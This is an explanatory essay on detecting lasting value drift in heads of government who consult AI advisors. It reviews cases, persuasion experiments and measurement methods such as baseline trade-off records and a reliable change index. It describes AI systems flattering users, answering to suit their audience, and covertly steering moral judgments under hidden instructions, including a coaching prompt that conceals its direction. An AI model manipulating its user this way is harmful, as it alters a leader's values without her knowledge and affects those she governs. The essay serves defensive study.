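# Detecting value drift in a leader caused by an AI advisor

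## What value drift in an advised leader is

Value drift in an advised leader is a lasting change in what a head of government or the head of a powerful company wants, partly caused by an AI system the leader regularly consults. Detecting such a change is a new problem because leaders have only recently begun consulting AI. Ulf Kristersson, as Sweden's prime minister, told the newspaper Dagens Industri in 2025 that he often used ChatGPT and the French service LeChat for a "second opinion", asking what others had done and whether his government should think the complete opposite. Critics objected that Swedes had elected him, not ChatGPT. His press secretary replied that the tools served more as a sounding board (Min, *Sweden's prime minister uses ChatGPT. How else are governments using chatbots?*).

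On 21 October 2026 South Korean President Lee Jae Myung posted a reply from Google's chatbot on X under the heading "I asked Gemini". The reply concerned whether the heads of a new investigating agency and of the prosecution service should attend Cabinet meetings. The opposition held that attendance would compromise an agency that might one day have to investigate the president. The reply went well beyond citing the statute and, as quoted in *李대통령 "중수청장 국무회의 배석불가는 억지"…AI답변 공개* (임, 2026), dismissed the opposition's case as sophistry and as unconstitutional. Opposition politicians then put their own questions to Gemini and published replies that leaned towards their position. One of them, Na Kyung-won, accused Lee of obtaining "a biased answer through a biased question". *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (Yi, 2026) reports that Lee's office maintained he had only checked facts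 about the law and had not asked an AI how to govern.

The American case became public ten months after it happened. *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a Time magazine account in which Donald Trump spent hours in the Oval Office in December 2025 asking Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, about his presidency and legacy. Trump also asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. According to an unnamed official who was present, Grok replied that Maduro was a repressive and deeply unpopular dictator whose downfall many Venezuelans would likely celebrate. The following month Trump ordered Maduro's capture, celebrations broke out, and Trump came away thinking Grok was ingenious. The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) is an agency report on congressional Democrats' demand that the White House preserve such exchanges.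 It says no evidence has emerged that the chatbot determined the operation.

These reports show little more than that leaders consulted AI. Trump's question about Venezuela was factual, and officials say he came away with a higher opinion of Grok. That is a change in trust, which could matter later, but none of the three accounts shows that a leader came to want something different. No study has tested a way of detecting such a change in a serving leader with an AI advisor. Most of the relevant evidence comes from experiments on ordinary users and from older research on attitudes, advice and personality.

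The *principal* is the person an advisor serves. Here that is always a leader of the kind just described, so the plainer word "leader" is enough. An *AI advisor* is an AI system that a leader consults repeatedly for information, options, recommendations or drafts. A single evening with Grok would not qualify, and whether Trump made a habit of it is unknown. When reporters asked him in September 2026 how he used AI, he answered, "Well, I don't want to tell you that" (Han, 2026, *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling*).

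Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, is a clearer fit. He told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often spends one to two hours a day with chatbots, Claude in particular, to structure his thoughts. He gives the chatbot loose ideas, asks for a structure and two or three further ideas, reflects, and repeats this four or five times. But in answer to a freedom of information request, his ministry denied that he had used chatbots at all in his role as minister. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, by the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, questions how this sort of thinking could fall outside a minister's job.

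*Value drift* is a lasting change in what a person wants for its own sake, or in how they weigh their goals. Most drift is likely to be in the weighing. Psychologists in the tradition of Shalom Schwartz treat values as goals that hold across situations and differ in relative importance. Almost every politician wants both liberty and order, but how much of one they would give up for the other can change. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) distinguishes a person's underlying hierarchy of values, which usually shifts over years, from the priorities active during one judgment. In its experiment, a short chat with an AI changed those priorities, but the effect had largely gone by the next task. A leader whose hard mood after a conversation passes by dinner has not drifted. Nobody has set a threshold in weeks or months, but a reasonable test is whether the change appears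 on several separate occasions when the leader has not just been talking to the advisor.

### Drift and the things that resemble it

A hypothetical President Lund came to politics from civil rights law and weighs civil liberties heavily against public order. In her first month she refuses to sign a bill that would let the police hold terrorism suspects for fourteen days without charge. She accepts that the bill might prevent some attacks, but thinks this doesn't justify the loss of liberty. Then she begins to consult an AI advisor every day. Two years later the same bill comes back and she signs it.

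Some rough arithmetic helps to show what might have happened. Say that the bill costs two units of liberty and that Lund at first expects it to bring four units of order. If she counts a unit of liberty as worth three of order, the cost is six and the gain is four, so she refuses. (No one carries such numbers in their head. They only keep apart things that a single signature runs together.)

Her factual beliefs may have changed. Suppose the advisor has supplied studies that persuade her the bill would bring seven units of order. Seven exceeds six, so she signs, though her values have not changed. Whether or not the studies are sound, she would go back to refusing if someone convinced her that the old estimate was right.

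Her tactics may have changed while her goal stayed the same. Parliament may have the votes for a thirty-day bill, and the advisor may have suggested signing the fourteen-day version to head it off. AlgorithmWatch's opening example is similar. In April 2025 the Trump administration announced tariffs, and observers who worked backwards from the figures arrived at a formula that several chatbots gave when asked how to fix trade deficits. AlgorithmWatch concedes that the link is unprovable. Even if chatbots did supply the formula, they supplied only a means, because an administration that asks how to cut trade deficits already wants to cut them.

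Or Lund may simply have deferred. The advisor recommended signing, its recommendations had mostly turned out well, and she had forty other papers to read that day. In that case, she would give her old answer if asked again with time to think and no recommendation in front of her. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude, also separates deference from harm. It treats deference as a problem only if it leads people to false beliefs, to value judgments that are not really theirs, or to actions at odds with their values.

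In the remaining case, which is value drift, the weight itself has changed. Lund now values a unit of liberty at one and a half units of order, so the liberty lost under the bill counts as three units of order against the four gained, and she signs. Restoring the old estimate or taking away the thirty-day bill does not change her mind, and she gives the same answer alone on a walk.

An observer who sees only the signature cannot tell these cases apart, and more signatures are of limited help. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) cites a formal result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that no one can work out from behaviour alone both what an agent prefers and how rational it is without adding normative assumptions. Lund's record of decisions fits both a president whose values have changed and one who has kept the same values but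 grown careless.

Sharma and colleagues make similar distinctions using the example of a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might mislead the person into thinking the land is scrub. It might pressure them, without their noticing, into believing that economic needs should override the environment. Or it might draft a public comment that fails to express what they think. The second case is closest to value drift. But Sharma and colleagues ask whether a judgment is authentic to the person's values, which assumes that those values are stable enough to judge against. Once Lund's values have drifted, signing the bill is authentic to them, so detection has to start from some record of Lund from before the drift.

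Over time, one category can also turn into another. Franklin and colleagues describe preference and behaviour as a loop, in which people act on what they want and come to want what they have been doing. If Lund defers on thirty security decisions and defends each of them on television, she may come to hold the values behind them. Deference is therefore some reason to check for drift later.

### Three questions for a detector

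Three questions about value drift in an advised leader need different evidence: whether the leader's values changed, whether the advisor caused the change, and whether the change is of a kind to worry about. People who argue about AI influence on politicians tend to conflate them.

Finding out whether Lund's values changed means comparing her with her earlier self. The main tool is a *baseline*, a dated record of her values from before she used the advisor or from soon after she started. People who have known her well for years can also make the comparison, less exactly, but they can notice things no questionnaire covers.

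It is harder to show that the advisor caused the change, because presidents change in office anyway. Lund might have moved toward order because of a bombing, two years of intelligence briefings, or age, even without an AI advisor. The relevant *counterfactual* is what she would have valued or chosen had she not used the advisor, all else equal. Nobody can observe this, so it has to be estimated. Logs of her conversations can show whether she or the advisor first made the case for order, and whether her language changed before or after the advisor's did, but they can't show what she would have thought without it.

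Even if both answers are yes, nothing has necessarily gone wrong, because the advisor may have given Lund a good argument that was new to her. Franklin and colleagues distinguish preference change in general from permissible preference change and from outright manipulation. To draw the line, they rely on *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about one's own preferences, and on preferences about how one's preferences should form. Lund might have said at the outset that she was willing to change her mind after hearing from victims of terrorism, but unwilling to have it changed by repetition or praise. A record of such statements, made in advance, provides a standard for judging the later change. Conversation logs also help, because a reviewer can see in them whether the advisor gave her arguments or something else. Her approval of the change afterwards is weaker evidence than it seems,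 because she would be judging the change by the same values that are under examination.

### Where drift could come from

An AI advisor can cause a leader's values to drift even if it is not pursuing hidden aims of its own while appearing helpful.

Flattery from the advisor could cause value drift. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of answers, and Sharma and colleagues note that such ratings can encourage sycophancy, the tendency to put agreement or flattery ahead of accuracy. They also found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than the baseline rate to conversations with a marked potential to distort beliefs, value judgments or actions. Suppose Lund types a harsh thought about the suspects on the night after an attack, and the advisor turns it into three well-argued paragraphs. It would do the same for a doubt about police powers on a calm day. But if she consults the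 advisor mostly in crises, it will build a case for her harsh thoughts far more often than for her doubts.

An AI's answers can change to suit their audience even when the user asks for rigour. AlgorithmWatch ran small tests with prompts like those an official might write. Each prompt named a politician from Germany's centre-left or centre-right party as the person the text would address. In one case, swapping the name reversed the answer about which policy the evidence most strongly supported, although the prompt had asked repeatedly for an evidence-based view. Other cases showed no such effect, so the tests establish that this can happen but not how often.

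A consistent slant, by contrast, pushes the same way whatever the leader's mood. Rahman and colleagues review audits in which mainstream chatbots express a narrow range of values, close to those of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic populations. An advisor with such a slant can influence a leader without recommending anything, by bringing up some considerations earlier than others and spending more words on them. AlgorithmWatch adds a version that would be especially hard to spot in government: presenting an institution's assumptions as neutral facts.

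A company that runs a chatbot can also give it standing instructions that users normally never see. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which five-minute chats with a bot instructed to shift people's moral judgments did so for two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect. The Democrats who wrote to the White House about Grok warned that the answers of a privately controlled chatbot could be manipulated, but neither the letter's supporters nor its critics have a public example of a developer using instructions to change what a head of government values.

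If the reasoning above is right, each source should leave a different trace. Drift from flattery would follow the leader's own impulses, so the leader would seem to be becoming more themselves. Drift from a slant should also appear in other heavy users of the same model. Drift from instructions could begin on the date the instructions changed and move in a direction that suits the company.

### Why a leader's drift matters more than an ordinary user's

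If Lund comes to care somewhat less about civil liberties, the change affects her bills, pardons, judicial appointments and orders to the police, and through them millions of people who never spoke to her advisor. The same change in an ordinary citizen may alter one vote. Individual drifts in a large population can also partly cancel out, at least when they come from flattery, which moves people in many different directions, but nothing offsets a single president's drift. Voters chose Lund partly for the priorities she started with, which is the serious point behind the jibe that Swedes had not elected ChatGPT. And anyone who wanted to influence a state's policy would gain far more by influencing one president's advisor than the chatbots of a thousand citizens.

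Hierarchy adds to value drift. AlgorithmWatch describes how chatbot answers can pass from officials to senior officials to ministers without anyone examining why some principles took priority over others. If the officials all prompt similar systems in similar ways, the advice that reaches ministers can look like consensus. Leaders also influence the advice they receive, because staff learn what a leader wants to hear and write accordingly.

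Sharma and colleagues argue that the effects of acting on distorted values compound for anyone, because people gradually end up in circumstances that reflect the distortion. A leader has unusual power to arrange those circumstances. Lund can replace the justice minister who keeps objecting to detention without charge, and after that she will hear the objection less. A journalist asked the computer scientist Joanna Bryson how anyone could tell whether a president was still in control or merely endorsing a machine's conclusion. Her reply emphasized the president's surroundings. In *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, Bryson (2026) wrote that powerful people have the greatest need of others around them who can call them to account, and that there is "no simple way to surveil for good use".

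## Why the leader is unlikely to notice

Asking President Lund is the simplest way to find out whether an advisor has changed her values, but her answer would be useful only if she noticed the influence as it happened or remembered her old values well enough to see that they had changed. Experiments suggest that most people do badly at both, though none of these experiments involved a head of government. In the experiments where an AI changed people's views, researchers had deliberately biased the AI, so the results show that an AI can change a user's opinions but not how often commercial chatbots do.

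### Noticing influence as it happens

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, recruited 54 young adults through the University of Hong Kong and analysed the 53 with complete data. Each person read eight short descriptions of wrongdoing, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, or a judge taking a case in which the defendant is a friend. For each case, they rated from 1 to 9 how immoral the act was and how much punishment it deserved, talked with a chatbot for five minutes, and rated the case again. In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot discussed the case and tried to move the immorality rating. In the other four, it chatted about something harmless, such as whether the person preferred cats or dogs. About two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight cases once more.

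Someone could write much the same instructions for a leader's advisor as the steering chatbot was given. They told the chatbot to act as an empathetic, neutral coach. It had to ask for the user's reasons, express understanding, and then raise considerations on one side, mostly as questions. To make someone more lenient, it would bring up the wrongdoer's motives or the pressure they were under. To make someone stricter, it would bring up foreseeable harm and the alternatives the wrongdoer had neglected. The instructions forbade it to reveal which way it was pushing.

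Ratings that began below 5 rose from an average of 3.2 to 4.4 right after the chat and 4.7 two weeks later, though this result comes from only 26 people. Ratings that began above 5 fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then 6.8. In the neutral rounds, the averages were 5.6, 5.5 and 5.4. Teng and colleagues write that the effect grew over the two weeks, but the difference between the second and third ratings was not statistically significant in either direction, so it is safer to say that the ratings did not move back.

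Whatever a person's first rating, the chatbot pushed them towards the middle of the scale. But extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle anyway when people answer a second time, because the first answer was extreme partly by chance, such as a misreading or a passing mood. This effect, called regression to the mean, would look exactly like persuasion here.

Teng and colleagues checked for regression to the mean by splitting the neutral rounds, like the steered ones, into high and low first ratings. Immediately after the chat, neither neutral group had moved significantly, while the steered ratings had, so regression does not appear to explain the immediate shift. The two-week result is less certain. Between the second and third ratings, high ratings in the neutral rounds fell, which Teng and colleagues attribute to regression, while the steered ratings held steady. They take this as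 a sign that the persuasion lasted. But it also means that some of the gap between steered and unsteered ratings had closed, and they report no test of how much remained when comparable ratings are compared. Their main comparison at two weeks does favour the steering chatbot, but it lets upward and downward movements in the neutral rounds cancel out, which would hide any regression.

The neutral rounds also covered a different subject. Thinking about a case for five minutes might soften an extreme view of it even without any persuasion. A better comparison would have been a chatbot that discussed the case even-handedly, or one that pushed some people away from the middle.

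The evidence that participants were unaware of the steering is thin, because nobody asked them whether they had noticed it. They rated how likeable and how convincing they found each chatbot, and Teng and colleagues inferred from the lack of a significant difference in ratings that participants had not noticed the influence. But a person can notice steering and still find it about as convincing as a chat about cats. With 53 participants, the study could also easily have missed a modest difference in ratings.

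Judgments about punishment moved much less. The steering chatbot shifted them slightly right after the conversation, but overall the shift had disappeared two weeks later. People it had pushed to be stricter did want more punishment at the follow-up, though not right after the conversation. Teng and colleagues point out that their instructions targeted only immorality ratings. For a leader, though, a judgment about punishment is closer to a decision. Lund might come to think detention without charge is less wrong, yet be no more willing to sign the bill. It is also unclear whether the participants' values drifted. Someone who has just spent five minutes on the pressures facing the manager may picture a more sympathetic manager, which is a change of belief about the case.

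Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, ran two experiments in which 2,582 participants wrote about public issues while an AI tool offered to complete their sentences, and asked them what they had noticed. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, gives the details. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in education. Some wrote unaided, some received suggestions of about 24 words that favoured testing, which they could insert with the tab key, and others read the tool's arguments as a list before they started. People who wrote with the tool ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than people who wrote alone, and the tool had a stronger effect than the list. Attitudes shifted even among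 the roughly 30 percent who never accepted a suggestion.

The second experiment recorded the opinions of its 1,097 participants weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, votes for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, so the researchers could compare each person with their earlier self. Again, people who used the tool moved towards its side, while the control group's opinions did not shift. Most users nevertheless described the suggestions as reasonable and balanced, and most denied that the tool had influenced their thinking. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, in which people who wrote about social media with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it, and more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

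Williams-Ceci and colleagues expected a warning to help, since warnings have had some success against misinformation. They told some participants about the bias beforehand and others immediately afterwards, but the shift was as large as without a warning. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* reports that warnings did reduce how much of an AI's bias people took on when they used it to classify tissue samples. A wary person can look for the correct classification of a tissue sample, but a president deciding how much liberty to give up for order has no correct answer to look for. Even if she knows that her advisor leans one way, she still has to work out how far it has moved her.

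Williams-Ceci and colleagues showed that influence can go unnoticed, but Dolan notes that they measured only short-term effects. Teng and colleagues' work suggests that influence can last, but it doesn't show that the influence went unnoticed. Lasting drift that the user never notices is a plausible inference from the two, but neither team demonstrated it.

### A debate that changed few minds

Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) got a different result in *Beyond One-Way Influence*. They gave each of 266 American adults one of fifty everyday controversies, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. Some debated for at least ten minutes with a chatbot that took the opposite side. Others debated a version that also had information about their background and opinions. A control group read a fixed statement of the opposing case. On a five-point scale, opinions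 moved by an average of 0.87 points after the ordinary debate, 0.93 after the personalized one and 0.75 after the statement. These differences were not statistically significant, and Jiang and colleagues conclude that people's opinions barely shifted.

Jiang and colleagues found only that debating a chatbot changed people's views no more than reading a statement did. All three of their groups shifted by more than the half point that Williams-Ceci and colleagues reported, but the figures aren't comparable because Jiang and colleagues counted shifts in either direction, including ordinary variation between a person's two answers. Without a group that saw no argument, they couldn't measure how large that variation was.

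The chatbot's stance moved further, by about 1.2 points in the ordinary debates and 1.5 in the personalized ones, mostly towards the person it was debating. Participants noticed that the gap had narrowed but greatly underestimated by how much. Even if a leader's own opinion doesn't change, she may mistake an advisor that has shifted towards her view for an independent one that happens to agree.

Three things could explain why the debaters held firm when the essay writers did not. First, the debating chatbot openly opposed people, so they had something to resist, while the writing tool seemed only to save them effort and the moral coach presented itself as neutral. Second, the debating chatbot made concessions, which eased the pressure on people over time. Third, the debaters spent their ten minutes producing reasons for their own view, whereas the essay writers produced, or at least had in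 front of them, reasons for the tool's view. Williams-Ceci and colleagues' finding that the tool influenced people more than the list of arguments did fits this third explanation best. No experiment has tested the three explanations against each other.

If it matters who produces the arguments, the risk of drift also depends on how a leader uses an advisor. Lund would run less risk asking the advisor to attack her position than asking it to draft her speech. Karsten Wildberger routinely has a chatbot structure his loose ideas, which is much closer to writing with help than to debating.

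### Remembering one's old values

If Lund missed the influence at the time, she would struggle to detect it later by comparing her current views with those she held two years ago, because she has no copy of her old opinions to consult. When someone asks what she thought about detention without charge when she took office, she starts from her present opinion, because it comes easily to mind, and then looks for reasons to think she used to see it differently. Most people regard their values as stable, so she finds few reasons and adjusts only a little. Her answer is close to her present view but feels like a memory, so she concludes that nothing has changed.

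*From Primary to Presidency* (Grady, Ditto and colleagues, 2023) reviews the research behind this account. In classic experiments, such as one by the psychologists D. J. Bem and H. K. McConnell (1970), people had to justify a position they disagreed with, and their attitudes moved towards it. Later they wrongly recalled that they had held the new attitude all along. A politician's job includes justifying positions, some of them accepted only as part of a compromise, so the set-up is less artificial for a president than it was for the participants.

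People's beliefs about change can also lead them to overestimate how much they have changed. Grady and colleagues cite evidence that people who expect to have changed, for example because they have just finished a self-improvement course, are more likely to remember their past selves as different. If Lund believes that holding office hardens everyone, she may remember having been softer than she was.

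In May 2016, Grady and colleagues asked 602 Americans to rate four presidential candidates from 0 to 100. Just before the November election, 414 of them rated the candidates again and then tried to recall their May ratings. Democrats who had not backed Hillary Clinton in the primary had given her an average of 42 in May and now gave her 51. They remembered having given her 47, so they had forgotten more than half of the change. Across all four candidates, people's current ratings were a better predictor of the ratings they remembered than their actual May ratings were. The more confident people were in their memory, the more closely it followed their current view.

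In January 2017 the researchers explained this bias to the remaining participants and asked whether it might have affected them. Only 24 percent of the 326 who answered said it might have. The rest include some whose answers did not mention memory. Some of those who saw no change had shifted their rating of Trump or Clinton by more than 30 points.

The method may have caused part of the effect. People gave their current rating shortly before they tried to recall the old one, on a similar scale, so the current rating could have biased their recall towards it. Grady and colleagues accept that they cannot rule this out, but argue that a person who repeats their current rating as their past one is still expressing a belief that nothing has changed. The written denials support this argument.

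People remembered plain choices more accurately. About nine in ten Democrats correctly remembered whether they had supported Clinton in the primary. Republicans were less accurate, and a quarter of those who had preferred another candidate remembered preferring Trump. Lund will certainly remember refusing to sign the bill, because her refusal is on the public record. She is more likely to forget how heavily liberty weighed with her at the time, and she can always attribute the refusal to something else, such as poor drafting. Value drift is mostly a change in such weights, which people remember least accurately, so this is the main argument for writing the weights down in advance.

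This also limits what an interviewer could learn by asking the leader. If her values had changed, she would probably still say "I have always thought this," just as she would if they hadn't. Her sincerity does not help the interviewer tell the difference, because the people in these studies were sincere too.

### Defending an answer one never gave

The mistake about the past can also come first and then change the attitude. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) used choice blindness, in which experimenters secretly switch a person's answer and see whether the person notices. People at a Swedish university marked on a tablet how far they agreed with twelve political proposals, such as returning schools from local to national control. The experimenter then went over four of the answers with each person,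 after the software had moved two of them to the opposite side of the scale. Everyone had to read out the position shown and could correct it at any time. Half of the participants also had to explain why they held that position.

Participants accepted about half of the altered answers in both the first experiment, with 140 people, and the second, with 232. In the second experiment, those who accepted an altered answer then gave reasons for an opinion they had never expressed. A few minutes later, participants in both experiments rated the same proposals on paper. Where they had accepted an altered answer, their new rating was on the opposite side from their original answer 73 percent of the time in the first experiment and 67 percent in the second. A week later, the figures were 41 and 47 percent. Between 11 and 17 percent of unaltered answers switched sides.

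People accepted the alteration more readily when they were already unsure, so these percentages come partly from their weakest opinions. A fairer estimate, which includes the alterations people caught, is that the altered answers moved about 12 or 13 points on a 100-point scale at first and roughly 5 to 7 points after a week. These shifts are much smaller, but they came from a single false report of the person's own view, with no argument from anyone else.

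Explaining the false answer seemed to increase its effect. When people accepted an altered answer, those who had given reasons for it moved about ten points further than those who had only read it out. This result is tentative because people who had to explain themselves also corrected more of the alterations, and those who still accepted them may have cared less about the issue. But it agrees with the older experiments in which people talked themselves into a position by defending it.

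An advisor could produce the same situation without meaning to deceive her. It might draft a speech that overstates how far Lund supports detention, or summarize past conversations in a way that records a passing remark as her settled view. If she doesn't catch the error and then defends the misstated view at a press conference, she is in much the same position as the Swedish participants. No one has published an experiment that tests this with an AI advisor's summaries of its user's opinions.

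### From students to presidents

Nearly all of this evidence comes from students and from people who take online surveys for small payments. A leader may well be harder to move. She has argued about liberty and order for decades, and her opponents will quote her old speeches back to her. In Strandberg and colleagues' experiments, people were more likely to correct an altered answer when their original opinion was strong and, broadly, when they were confident of it. In the second experiment, people who scored well on a short test of analytical reasoning also corrected more. Political involvement made no difference, but fewer than one in ten participants belonged to a party, so this is weak evidence about professional politicians.

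Confidence can also make drift harder to notice. Being sure of an opinion helped people spot a false version of it, but in the election study, people who were more confident in their memories had more distorted ones. An experienced leader is likely to have a lot of both kinds of confidence.

Studies of other professionals suggest that expertise may not help a leader notice an AI advisor's influence. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes an experiment in which estate agents with an average of seven to nine years' experience saw listings with altered prices. The false prices swayed the agents as much as they swayed students. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while the agents largely denied it and credited their professional judgment. In another study, the 6 most skilled of 50 mammogram readers became worse at finding difficult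 cancers when they used a computer aid. Knowing about AI may not help either. In an experiment Requarth cites, people solved law school admission questions with ChatGPT, and those with greater AI literacy were more confident about their performance but judged it less accurately.

None of these tasks involved values. They are better evidence of whether experienced people notice an influence than of whether their priorities would shift. Requarth's own distinction explains why noticing an influence might not prevent such a shift. An expert can reject every bad suggestion without noticing that the suggestions have changed which questions seem worth asking. Lund could throw out every paragraph her advisor writes on detention and still come to treat the length of detention as the issue, when she used to ask whether the police should have the power at all.

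A leader could also have far more exposure than Teng and colleagues' participants, who spent twenty minutes in total with the steering chatbot. A leader who matched Wildberger's one to two hours a day on 200 days a year would spend 600 to 1,200 times as long. The effect would not grow in proportion, since opinions can only move so far and people may learn to discount a familiar advisor. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports that people became more biased after 300 rounds of judging faces alongside a biased AI, but no one has run a comparable experiment on political values over months.

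Unlike the experimental chatbots, a leader's advisor would usually have no hidden instructions, and if it has no consistent slant, months of use might leave her values roughly unchanged. Flattery is the more likely problem. Requarth describes a study of eleven current models, which affirmed users' positions nearly 50 percent more often than human respondents did. People trusted the flattering answers more and often called them objective. In a 1997 experiment, participants who were praised by a computer felt better about their performance and rated the computer as more competent, even when the researchers had told them the praise was meaningless. If an advisor strengthens what Lund already half believes, there is no outside opinion for her to notice, and if someone asked where her harder line on detention came from, she could truthfully say that she had thought of it first.

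## Recording a leader's values before the advisor arrives

President Lund will probably not remember how much she once valued liberty, so someone has to write it down before the advisor arrives. The record must be precise enough for a stranger to compare with her answers two years later. Most of what politicians write about their values is too vague for this or mixes their values with other things.

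### What to write down

A slogan such as "freedom and security" doesn't specify how much of one Lund would give up for the other. She could campaign on it twice even if, in between, she became willing to give up only half as much of one for the same amount of the other. Her policy positions are more specific, but like her signature on the detention bill, they also depend on her factual beliefs and tactics. A position may stay the same because a change in her beliefs cancelled out a change in her values.

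A forced trade-off avoids much of this by fixing the facts and making her give something up. An interviewer might tell Lund to assume that fourteen-day detention would put 200 innocent people a year in a cell and save ten lives over the same period, and then ask whether she would sign. If she refuses, the interviewer raises the number of lives until she accepts. Suppose she first accepts at 60. If two years later she accepts at 30, she has halved the weight she gives to liberty, which is the change in the earlier arithmetic from three units of order to one and a half. New studies of the bill should make no difference, because the question already states what the bill would do. (In practice they may make some. A president who has stopped trusting police estimates could discount the figure without mentioning it.)

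The trade-offs should cover goals that compete in her job, and Schwartz's theory of values can help the interviewer choose them. *Values characteristics of Chinese college students with upper-level learning engagement* summarizes the theory as two conflicts. Wanting independence and new experience conflicts with wanting security, conformity and tradition, while wanting power and achievement conflicts with concern for other people's welfare. The detention bill tests the first conflict. The interviewer should also test the second, since a president who slowly came to care more about her own power might never sign a bill that revealed it.

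Interviewers can also force choices among general values. In best–worst scaling, a person looks at a short list of values, picks the most and least important, and repeats this with other lists. *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking* reports that people answer more consistently on retest with this method than when they rank the values. The retests came within minutes, so they measured the method's precision but not how stable values are over a presidency.

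The interviewer can use fixed scenarios for judgments that are hard to express as a price. The cases of wrongdoing that Teng and colleagues used can serve as a model. Lund might rate a dozen scenarios closer to her own work, such as a minister who hides a report until after an election, or an ally who tortures a prisoner and passes on what the prisoner said. The interviewer keeps the exact wording for later use.

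Lund should also give her reasons aloud and without help, and the interviewer should write them down word for word. "The state must not lock up people it cannot charge" and "the police would abuse the power" both lead her to refuse the bill, but only the first is mainly about what she values. If she gave the second reason and later accepts the bill because a new body oversees the police, that is no reason to suspect drift. The interviewer can also ask in the same session which ways of changing her mind she would accept, since her answers will matter if she later approves of a change.

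A standard questionnaire can pick up changes in areas that nobody thought to write a trade-off about, and it allows comparison with other people. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review of published measures, found that researchers used Schwartz's model more than any other model of values, and that his portrait questionnaires performed best among the instruments based on it. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* describes the revised version, which gives scores for 19 values. Respondents read 57 short descriptions of a person of their own gender, such as someone who thinks it important to care for nature, and rate from 1 to 6 how similar that person is to them. The questionnaire is a poor substitute for the trade-offs because Lund could mark every description as very like her without having to give anything up.

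### How large a change has to be

Lund's second set of answers will differ from her first even if her values are the same, because she may be tired or read a question differently. Psychotherapists have the same difficulty when they want to know whether one patient has improved or only scored better by luck. Jacobson and Truax (1991), in *Clinical Significance*, set out a reliable change index for this purpose. It divides the change in a person's score by the change that measurement error would typically produce:

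index = (second score − first score) ÷ (SD × √(2(1 − r)))

SD is the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary between people. The reliability, r, is the correlation between the scores that the same people get on two occasions. The typical error in a single score is SD × √(1 − r), and the formula includes a 2 because both scores contain error. If nothing had changed, the index would fall outside ±1.96 by chance only about 5 percent of the time, so Jacobson and Truax treat a value outside that range as a sign of real change. In their example, a patient moves from 32.5 to 47.5 on a scale with an SD of 7.5 and an r of 0.80. The typical error in the difference is 4.74 and the index is 3.16, so they conclude that the patient has changed.

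Suppose a psychologist combines Lund's trade-off answers into a liberty score with an SD of 1 and an r of 0.85. The divisor is then √0.3, or about 0.55. If Lund's score falls by 1.5, the index is 2.74 and the psychologist flags a change. If it falls by 0.8, the index is 1.46 and the psychologist does not flag a change. That fall may still be real, but the psychologist cannot distinguish it from chance with only two measurements.

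An r of 0.85 is optimistic. *Development and Validation of the Values Internalization Scale* reports correlations of 0.60 to 0.69 when 184 people retook a values test after five weeks, and it cites averages of about 0.65 for two of Schwartz's measures. With an r of 0.65, even the fall of 1.5 gives an index of 1.79, which is too low to raise a flag. Lund's score would have to move by more than 1.64 standard deviations, about the distance from the middle of the population to the top or bottom 5 percent. A single retest could therefore miss a large change in a president's values.

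Higher figures are available for internal reliability, which measures how well the answers within one sitting agree with each other. *Personal Values and Psychological Well-Being Among Emerging Adults* gives 0.85 for the group of values that includes security, tradition and conformity. *Reliable and Clinically Significant Change (RCSC)*, a guide for therapists, recommends using internal reliability in the index, because a retest correlation mixes measurement error with real change between the two tests. In Lund's case that mixture is an advantage, because the psychologist wants to know whether her values have changed more than people's ordinarily do over the same period. The best r would therefore come from people who took the test two years apart.

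Adding sittings helps more than using a better formula. If Lund answers three times before the advisor arrives and three times at the follow-up, and the psychologist compares the averages, the smallest detectable change falls from 1.07 to 0.62 with an r of 0.85, and from 1.64 to 0.95 with an r of 0.65. This assumes that errors on different days are independent, so Lund would need enough time between sittings to forget some of her answers.

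The index also depends on the reference group whose answers supplied the SD and r. According to *Reliable change criterion calculator*, the threshold is imprecise unless that group is very large, and no large group of heads of government has taken any of these tests. Lund may answer more consistently than an ordinary respondent, which would make a smaller change meaningful, or she may answer more tactically. And if the psychologist checks all 19 of Schwartz's values separately, about one will be flagged by chance on average. The psychologist should therefore name the few trade-offs that matter most before seeing any follow-up answers.

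Jacobson and Truax recognized that a reliable change may still be unimportant. They judged importance by whether a patient had ended up closer to the average of healthy people than to that of people with the disorder. This test can't be applied to a president's weight on liberty, because there is no healthy population of presidents to define the correct weight. A more practical test is whether the change would alter her decisions on choices she is likely to face. A move from 60 lives to 30 matters if the bills that reach her desk would plausibly save 40.

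### Comparing with the first record

Suppose a psychologist tests Lund every few months and her liberty score falls by 0.3 each time. With an r of 0.85 and no measurement noise, the results look like this:

| Follow-up | Total fall | Index against the previous test | Index against the original record |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Second | 0.6 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| Third | 0.9 | 0.55 | 1.64 |
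| Fourth | 1.2 | 0.55 | 2.19 |
| Fifth | 1.5 | 0.55 | 2.74 |

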